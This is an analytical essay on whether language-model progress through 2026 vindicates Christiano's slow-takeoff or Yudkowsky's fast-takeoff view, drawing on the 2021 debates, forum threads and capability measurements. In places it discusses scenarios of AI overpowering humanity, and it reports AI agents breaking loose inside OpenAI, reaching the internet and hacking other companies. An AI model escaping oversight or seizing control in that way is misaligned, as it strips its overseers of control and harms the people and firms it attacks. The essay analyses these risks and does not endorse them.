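# Did large language models prove Christiano or Yudkowsky right about AI takeoff?

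## What Christiano and Yudkowsky each predicted

AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far beyond them, and the resulting change in the world. Its speed matters because it determines how much warning people get. In a takeoff that lasts years, researchers can watch weaker systems misbehave and governments have time to react, but in one that lasts days, the safety methods that exist at the start have to work.

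Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have come to represent the two sides. Christiano researches alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He had already debated a version of this question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

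Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*, a blog essay published that February. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in a private Discord chat, and Christiano joined him that evening to discuss it. MIRI (2021) published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) on 22 November. The exchange is bad-tempered in places and hard to follow, but it is still the closest they have come to a joint statement of where they differ.

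### What "slow" means

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "slow" and "fast" takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the terms by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, with decades or centuries being slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Christiano defined them by economic growth. Under his doubling test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also proposed a version with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

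World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So even a "slow" takeoff would be a worldwide boom far beyond any in living memory, and "slow" doesn't imply that it would come late. The four-year doubling must also be complete before a one-year doubling begins. If AI raised growth to 20% a year and a one-year doubling began two years later, the takeoff would count as "fast", even if those two years had felt gradual.

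AI Impacts, a research group that looks to history for clues about AI, checked whether the world economy had ever failed this test by doubling in *n* years without first completing a doubling in 4*n* years or less. It found two such cases in the historical estimates, both around the rise of farming. Christiano had meant to set his threshold beyond any precedent. He admitted the error, though he doubted the estimates.

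Christiano also liked to say that slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. This mostly makes sense if the date at which superintelligence arrives is held fixed, because the years before that date are already wild in a slow takeoff but look ordinary in a fast one. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so the big effects also come later, counting from 2021. He has a point about the dates, but Christiano's phrasing holds up as a description of the shape of the rise. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a slow takeoff to the face of Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still too steep to want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model is the subject of that piece, expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (by economic value) to all of them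 in about three years.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument has two main premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly powerful one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power.

Christiano argued from those premises that the profit motive would make AI takeoff gradual. If someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of huge profits. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system. He guessed that AI good enough for 50% growth a year would come years, rather than months,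 before AI good enough for 100% growth. He therefore expected overwhelmingly powerful AI to arrive in a world that earlier AI was already changing drastically.

This argument depends on people looking for the profits. Christiano granted that technology jumps where few people are trying. Both men kept returning to the example of Go, where individual programmers had set the pace until the AI company DeepMind put a large team on it and its program AlphaGo broke the trend. Christiano expected no such jump near the end of AI development, because by then a huge industry would already have found the easy improvements. He added that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if research spending ever rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

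*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more structural reason to expect smooth progress. When the parts of a problem complement each other, a leap in one part leaves the others as bottlenecks, so the whole improves much less than that part did. However, the same paper cites a study by Grace and colleagues that documented several historical jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

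Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. He expected an AI that was mediocre at this to come before one that was great at it. People working with AI would at some point make progress twice as fast as people without it. The next doubling of speed might then take six months, and the one after that three. This would be runaway growth, but each step would follow from the one before. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, doubling its abilities roughly every year, and saw no reason for this to happen when it was doubling them every ten seconds. He also argued that if a prototype could go from nothing to superintelligence in a day, there must have been one years earlier that could do it in a month, and that one would have got there first.

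But he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to how good the AI was, and then one day changed their minds.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky more or less accepted the first premise. He said there is always some precursor if you look hard enough. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has 95% of the effect, or even 10%. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical, and it did next to nothing. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

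Yudkowsky's main example was the chimpanzee. Chimps have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Natural selection made a fairly small change to an ape brain, for chipping handaxes and outwitting other apes, and the result could also do nuclear physics and metallurgy. Yudkowsky concluded that there is a *core of generality*, a mechanism of thought that, once found, carries over to almost every domain. AI developers could stumble on it as evolution did, and the systems from just before would be a poor guide to the ones just after. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, lacked this core. In his view, gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, had produced broad but shallow competence wherever huge datasets were available.

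Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in 2018. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building up a culture, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused until our ancestors stumbled on them. AI companies want useful machines, so they will make easy improvements as soon as anyone can find them. At Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared evolution to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Its sales go from almost nothing to millions when it sets one up, but only a very odd company would wait that long. Yudkowsky conceded that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when people deliberately aim for generality, but he still held that the human case shows what there is to find.

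Alexander concluded that the analogy deserved little weight, which seems right. The chimp example shows that a jump of this kind is possible. But it is a single example from evolution, which selects for reproductive success rather than intelligence, so it can't show how likely a jump is when thousands of well-paid people are searching for every smaller gain along the way.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads, on average, to *k* neutrons in the next generation. One starting neutron therefore becomes *k*ⁿ neutrons, on average, after *n* generations. At *k* = 0.999, the reaction dies out after about 1,000 neutrons in total. If *k* is just 0.2% higher, at 1.001, there are about 22,000 neutrons after 10,000 generations, and the number keeps growing. If AI research by AI works the same way, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might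 come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it. Christiano's prediction that the mediocre one would come first would then be true but useless.

The nuclear comparison has problems. Alexander objected that nothing in AI corresponds to neutrons dying off, so any system that can keep improving itself is already above the threshold and only its speed is in question. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* distinguishes the speed of a nuclear explosion from how abrupt an advance the bomb was. Older explosives also ran on chain reactions. The bomb was an abrupt advance because it moved from chemical to nuclear energy, and, as the forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* explains, there are only a few kinds of energy source, with a huge gap between those two. So the comparison works for AI only if intelligence has a similar gap. Yudkowsky's candidate for that gap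 is the core of generality, which returns the argument to the chimp comparison.

None of this would prevent weaker AI from making the world rich along the way, but Yudkowsky thought law and bureaucracy would. By 2021, he said, designing a vaccine took a day and the rest of the wait was for permission, so an AI that could design one in an hour would change nothing. Self-driving cars need approval too, and building houses is already close to illegal in many places, which AIs would find no easier to deal with. In his view, only an AI clever enough to get around the rules could have much effect on such an economy, and an AI that clever would be dangerous. World GDP also adds up so many processes, with so many bottlenecks, that a leap in one of them barely shows.

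Christiano didn't think this proved enough. He argued that factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors could all be improved, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse these improvements.

Yudkowsky's stated main prediction followed from all of these: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI taking the solar system apart over a few days counted as that one-year doubling.

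Yudkowsky also thought the fatal system could emerge outside mainstream AI research, even if that research was receiving a trillion dollars. He thought most big inventions started as odd prototypes away from the main flow of investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. He could imagine heavily funded research leading directly to AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do the full range of human intellectual work), but that sounded less like the history of technology he knew.

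### Why the two views are hard to score

Alexander summarizes the difficulty as "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Yudkowsky's view allows for smooth trends, rising investment and a series of useful products until the last stage, while Christiano's view requires them, so a smooth year is only weak evidence for Christiano's view.

A decade of smooth progress would favor Christiano's view only slightly. If, to use invented numbers, his view gives such a decade a 90% chance and Yudkowsky's gives it 70%, observing one shifts the odds toward Christiano by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Four years of 19% growth would be much stronger evidence, because Yudkowsky thought that very unlikely. With invented chances of 70% and 5%, the factor would be 14. Decisive evidence for Yudkowsky's view would arrive at about the same time as the end of the world.

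Christiano found this exasperating, especially because Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo and GPT-3 as events that had surprised gradualists. When the two discussed the subject again on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, Christiano said that he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels and practically everything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. He said Yudkowsky's view would be fine if it came with some prediction about how AI would look different before the end of the world. He could accept that their real disagreement produced no tests in advance, but he thought that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for ordinary events as they happened.

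Yudkowsky replied that his more confident claims were about what happens once AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere" and the turbulence dies down. Before that, he expected things to be weird but didn't predict how. He said that in the near term both of them would extrapolate straight-line trends for as long as there were any to extrapolate. He invited Christiano to publish his own forecast of the next five years and take credit for what he got right, even if no one had disagreed with it. Christiano answered that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterward how much the world looked the way he had predicted.

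Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before the world ended. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard, and said that if AI clearly caused it, it would sound much more like Christiano's story coming true than his own. But Christiano could win the bet as soon as such a year occurred, while Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first, when no one would be left to pay him. They later settled on a narrower question about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

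Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff as the doubling test defines it, and perhaps 10 to 20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky described. A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would therefore be only weak evidence against his forecast.

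## Who claims vindication, and what Yudkowsky concedes

Most of the argument over who was right has taken place in forum comments, and much of it concerns a chart that Yudkowsky published in 2008. He wrote that a chimp couldn't tell the village idiot from Einstein, and the chart puts the two men almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, with the chimp far behind.

The chart has no labelled axes, so people interpret it differently. Some think it is about how much room there is above Einstein, and language models provide little evidence about that. Others treat it as a forecast that AI will take a long time to reach the village idiot and then hardly any time to reach Einstein. One commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that if GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly a chimp and GPT-4, from 2023, was already past the village idiot, AI should then have reached Einstein within about a year. The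 commenter doubted that even Yudkowsky believed this.

In 2025 someone on X called the chart completely wrong, and Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had long considered the chart the most obvious mistake made by Yudkowsky's circle, posted the reply on LessWrong. The comments on his post include nearly every position on who was right.

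### The case for Christiano

One commenter in the thread had just reread part of the 2021 discussion and thought Christiano looked "mildly better" because he had predicted more investment, revenue and impact before AGI, and smoother improvement at coding. The commenter hedged this quick take, noting that Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions, that Christiano seemed to have been wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia, and that Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet.

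Another commenter, who used to work at MIRI, remembered an older and stronger claim. This person had understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The commenter added that many of the forecasts by people around MIRI at the time only make sense if you believe that.

Yudkowsky's words in the Hanson debate partly support this. He expected a sudden local jump in capability, and by "fast" he meant "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought the resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. But he doesn't say there how capable the AI would be before the jump. Scott Alexander does in his example of a hard takeoff, where a toy AI is as smart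 as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

AI has been doing useful intellectual work for several years without overpowering humanity, so language models did not jump straight from being unable to do such work to overpowering us. A jump that starts from a fairly capable AI could still happen, and the Hanson passage doesn't rule it out.

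Some people go well beyond "mildly better", such as the LessWrong commenter who declared the debate "largely won (by slow takeoff)". Another commenter, who expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, gave a more careful estimate. The gradual view predicted a lot of investment, which came, while Yudkowsky's view made almost no prediction about it. The commenter thought this should shift the odds toward slow takeoff by a factor of about two. Someone who was 80% sure of a fast takeoff would drop to 67%, but someone who was 99% sure would drop only to 98%.

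### The case for Yudkowsky

Other people in the thread thought the chart might hold up very well. One argued that until December 2024 the best available language model barely reasoned, and plenty of people thought such models never would. Eight months later, two systems based on language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. If AI then reached Einstein's level within a couple of years, this commenter said, the whole process would have been very short. Another commenter said they would call the curve close to vertical even if getting there took ten more years, two theoretical breakthroughs and another slump in AI research.

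The eight months depend on a generous choice of starting date, since OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 that September. Even with a few months added, the crossing was very quick by the standards of most technologies. But Christiano's slow takeoff would be quick too, so a crossing that looks short on a historical scale fits both forecasts. Someone in the thread replied to the Olympiad argument with the Hanson passage, and complained that newcomers to the debate don't realize how fast a takeoff the fast side originally meant.

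A better defense of the chart concerns the design of minds rather than dates. One commenter observed that the best and the mediocre models of 2025 had roughly the same architecture and training and differed mainly by tweaks, as Yudkowsky had said of Einstein and the village idiot. The commenter used the chart to predict that the chips, energy and quantity of code behind the best models of 2025 would already be enough to train and run a superintelligence, with only ordinary human improvements to the methods. Forecasts based on scaling trends suggest that progress will need many more chips. If the commenter is right, there is already a lot of unused capacity, which a sudden jump would need.

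Two other commenters tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's picture with language models' slow progress through the human range. One suggested that the models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge, which raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence would. The other argued that models learn by imitation, so they quickly reach roughly the level of the ordinary people who supply plenty of the internet's text. No comparable amount of text by geniuses exists, so researchers have to work for each gain after that. On either account, a different kind of AI might still cross the same range quickly. An opponent replied that there was no slowdown to explain, because models had improved at least as quickly after GPT-4 as before it.

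### The case that nobody has run the test

Adam Scholl, also in the thread, asked what evidence about takeoff anyone could have yet. AI had not visibly affected world GDP, so by Christiano's doubling test takeoff hadn't started.

A commenter answered that it had, though under conditions nobody had modeled. Language models weren't AGI, but they were better than most humans in some areas and were already speeding up programming and mathematics. Scholl replied that Christiano had expected "crazy stuff" to be happening before incredibly powerful AI arrived, and in 2025 the world was clearly not that transformed. So anyone who thinks that takeoff has begun, or that AGI is close, should expect a takeoff that Christiano would call fast. (Scholl personally expected neither.)

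This is the best argument in the thread, because it uses short timelines as evidence against Christiano's view. An earlier LessWrong commenter had reasoned that if human-level AI arrives in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should be doubling in 2029 and should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028. The commenter recalled Christiano saying in conversation that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years, and invited him to correct any mistake in that recollection.

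The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If the takeover came in November 2027, a year after Mowshowitz wrote, any four-year doubling of output completed before it would have had to begin by November 2023. With ordinary growth of 3% in the first three of those years, output would have to grow by more than 80% in the last one. Such a takeoff would fail Christiano's test, or pass it only technically. His new prediction is consistent with his earlier views, since he gave fast takeoff about a 30% chance in 2021, and the alarm fits his expectation that people would see weaker AI first. But it would be odd to say that this future vindicated the slow takeoff he gave the other 70%.

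One commenter, replying to the claim that slow takeoff had won the debate, said the fast side had always expected progress to speed up once AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. The commenter found the smoothness so far mildly surprising, but said most of the historical debate had been about something else.

Part of the confusion comes from the definitions. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" and prefers to measure takeoff by AI's effect on the outside world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each calendar year. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI very soon but expect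 it to transform the physical world very slowly. Two people can therefore agree on what language models have done so far and still disagree about takeoff.

Steven Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong thing to look at. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that they aren't AGI and that a far more powerful, fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered. He says existing AI was nowhere near being able to, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He thinks human intelligence basically comes from the cortex, which he describes as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Once researchers find something like it, he expects them to need very little further research to get from the first unimpressive results to superintelligence. Takeoff would then be extremely sharp and local even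 without recursive self-improvement, and the AI might be able to take over before its makers had used it for anything, inside the company or outside. He guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

If Byrnes is right, the smooth progress of language models is evidence about language models and little else. He complains that most safety researchers place his scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He attributes the disagreement to their expectation, which he doesn't share, that language models will scale to superintelligence.

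The commenter with the two-to-one estimate disagreed about how much depends on that, because a new kind of AI would probably also need a lot of computing power, and a worse version would probably still come first, as Christiano had argued. This commenter gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before anyone bigger got to powerful AI. But the commenter did not dismiss the fast view, and gave about a 20% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress at some point before wildly superhuman AI.

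Byrnes's position is coherent, but Yudkowsky's defenders can't accept it and still use the Olympiad argument. If language models are the wrong kind of AI, their quick successes can't be evidence for fast takeoff any more than their smooth progress can be evidence against it.

### What has surprised Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has said several times what he didn't expect. In another of MIRI's late 2021 conversations, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3's shallow pattern-matching was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's, and Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. But Yudkowsky didn't believe that you could scale the same design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and get something equivalent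 to a human.

He also conceded that the interval from village idiot to Einstein on the chart was "a little broader" than he had thought, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional to world-beating. Even so, he thought machines were crossing such ranges in less and less time, as Go had taken less time than chess. He said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that held humanlike conversations and were ambitious enough to run their own corporations, but still weren't much good at science. The chatbots of 2023 could hold the conversations but couldn't run a company, so they didn't fit this description.

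Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on whether AI could become better at science than a village idiot without having general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that such systems couldn't reach even the village idiot's level, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Fluent paragraphs about economics didn't impress Yudkowsky. He said that even a later model that could hold its own against an economics professor wouldn't show scientific ability if it had found its points on the internet.

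Elsewhere in the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky said he could now imagine people scaling a system to human level or beyond without recursive self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary. That meant capabilities could rise fast before any self-improvement began, but it also made it more plausible that AI would "hang out" for a while at levels short of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2023 that GPT-4 had got further than he expected from "stack more layers", meaning building bigger versions of the same kind of network. He allowed that OpenAI might also have changed the design, since it hadn't published the details. He was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 would not end the world.

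Patel asked Yudkowsky whether this made him expect a more incremental takeoff. Yudkowsky said he now thought it "a bit more" likely that AI would stay around human level for a time, with strange results, and that GPT-4 was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He thought he had found it too easy to imagine an AI with all the capabilities and had spent too little time imagining one with only some of them. But when Patel asked how his model of intelligence had changed, he answered "Very little." He still expected foom no later than when AIs became better than people at building AI. When Patel asked how long they would stay near human level before that, Yudkowsky shrugged.

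Yudkowsky made his plainest admission in his 2025 reply on X, where he wrote that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that he had won the one clear bet his peers offered on the matter, and that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also said models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. If that last point is right, models had been crossing that distance for little more than a year when he wrote, and he was conceding less than he seemed to be.

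Scholl wondered whether the admission made sense, since he took the chart to be about the space above Einstein. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy and began to withdraw his criticism. Yudkowsky then joined the thread to tell him that he didn't need to. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (September 2026) review the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book about superhuman AI. They describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. That sounds a lot like the strange near-human period Yudkowsky had begun to expect in 2023. They also write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its model Mythos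 by March. It is hard to rank such a model below the village idiot in intelligence. Either gradient descent has produced some general intelligence after all, or it can go much further without general intelligence than Yudkowsky suspected in 2021.

### Which surprises matter for takeoff speed

Yudkowsky was surprised that language models were the method that worked, and told Patel that he wouldn't have named them in 2012. Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language in 2018, so Christiano may deserve some credit for judging research directions well. But his argument for slow takeoff doesn't depend on which method worked.

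How far neural networks have scaled is mostly evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive and how people will build it. Yudkowsky treated it that way when he stopped ruling out a catastrophe from GPT-6. If bigger networks keep getting better, progress may simply follow spending, as Christiano would expect. But a method that works this well might also produce a system far more capable than people before anyone is ready.

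On Bostrom's definition, the time AI spends near human level is the length of the takeoff, or at least of its first part. If AI has been at human level for a year, the takeoff can't last only hours. A longer period near human level also gives weaker AI more time to earn money and change the economy, which Christiano's argument requires.

Even so, the answer depends on when AI came near human level. By December 2026, it had been there for almost four years if GPT-4 was the first model to qualify, or about two if o1 was. Byrnes thinks AI isn't there yet. Progress may also speed up. The commenter with the two-to-one estimate thought that a tenfold increase in effective computing power currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance. The commenter could easily imagine the same increase producing a gain of four to six standard deviations once AI reached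 AGI, in which case AI would pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

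## Did capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps?

Whether capabilities rose smoothly or in jumps depends on the measure. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and pretraining loss measures how badly they do it. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measures this loss on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76, a typical probability of 47%.

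A small, steady improvement can look like a leap because one mistake can ruin a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will succeed on about 5% of its attempts. At 99% per step it will succeed on about 37%, and at 99.9% on about 90%.

A smooth loss curve is weaker evidence for Christiano than it looks, because his argument was about what AI can do in the world. When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

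People at MIRI preferred a different version of the question. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a 2018 forum post, MIRI's Nate Soares said that nobody thinks DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero made sudden leaps as it learned, but that it also wasn't just AlphaGo with a bit more training. DeepMind had rebuilt the design, and the new system learned along a much steeper curve. Soares thought the real disagreement was about whether early AGI would improve mainly through existing systems progressing along their learning curves or through new systems with steeper ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one, and that leaps within a single system's training mattered only if they led to that.

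### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 made about a hundred times larger, so it was an existing design moving further along its scaling curve. GPT-4 probably was too, though OpenAI published little about it. Yudkowsky himself was surprised by how far "stack more layers" had gone.

Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) tested how much the designs mattered by training small models that combined public designs and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and the experiment couldn't include the companies' secret methods. Still, none of the design changes it tested looks comparable to the rebuilding of AlphaGo.

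Reasoning models, the biggest change in AI between 2023 and 2025, fit MIRI's description better. OpenAI took the kind of network it already had and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train it to work through problems at length. The resulting improvement didn't show up in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 142.5. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the later model o3 scored 149, again with roughly the same loss.

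The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, and the best score on it began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, looked for the same acceleration on four measures and found it on three. On the fourth, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of work.

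So Soares was right that a new kind of training could put AI on a steeper curve. But he also thought a new system would sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon", and a doubling of the slope is a far smaller change than that.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates how long they would take. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance falls to 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

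In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

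Individual models do run ahead of the trend. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra responded with a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

A common way to measure such a jump is by how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. Going from 320 minutes to 12 hours is about 1.2 doublings. At the old pace of 196 days per doubling, that would have taken about seven and a half months, so Opus 4.6 arrived about five months early. At the 89-day pace, it was only about one month early. Grace and colleagues found historical jumps in other technologies that equaled a century of progress, far more than either figure.

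The acceleration may be partly an artifact of METR's tasks. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed them and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a horizon of about an hour. But the horizon still doubled roughly every 113 days after that, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. This is a crude estimate from two models, but it suggests that much of the acceleration was real.

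The trend is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR warned that its older set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a sudden jump above that level in the spring of 2026 would have been hard to measure.

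AI looks less capable on real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. If real work is that much messier than the test tasks, even a jump in test performance may affect the economy gradually, as Christiano would expect.

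### A benchmark that leapt

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

A score that can only run from 0 to 100% will jump like this even if the underlying ability grows steadily, so what looks like the kind of jump Yudkowsky had in mind may not be one. Suppose the odds of success start at 1 to 99 and double every month. After eight months they are 256 to 99, or 72%. The benchmark was also new, and its designers had chosen puzzles that AI failed, so there was no earlier trend to break. Still, a low score gives little warning of a leap. Someone who concluded from the March result that AI lacked some basic ability would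 have been proved wrong about eight months later.

### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether loss curves would look distinctive near the core of generality, the mechanism of thought that Yudkowsky expected AI to stumble on. OpenAI's pretraining loss curve changed distinctively in February 2026. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published its record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

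The size of the bend depends a good deal on how flat the line was before it. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the curve bent because OpenAI fixed its problems just as a backlog of ordinary human research arrived. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is true but calls it the hypothesis to beat, which seems fair. In MIRI's terms, it would mean an old curve resuming after a stall.

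The size of the bend is uncertain too. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that it might be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The acceleration could be fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss curve, published in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly.

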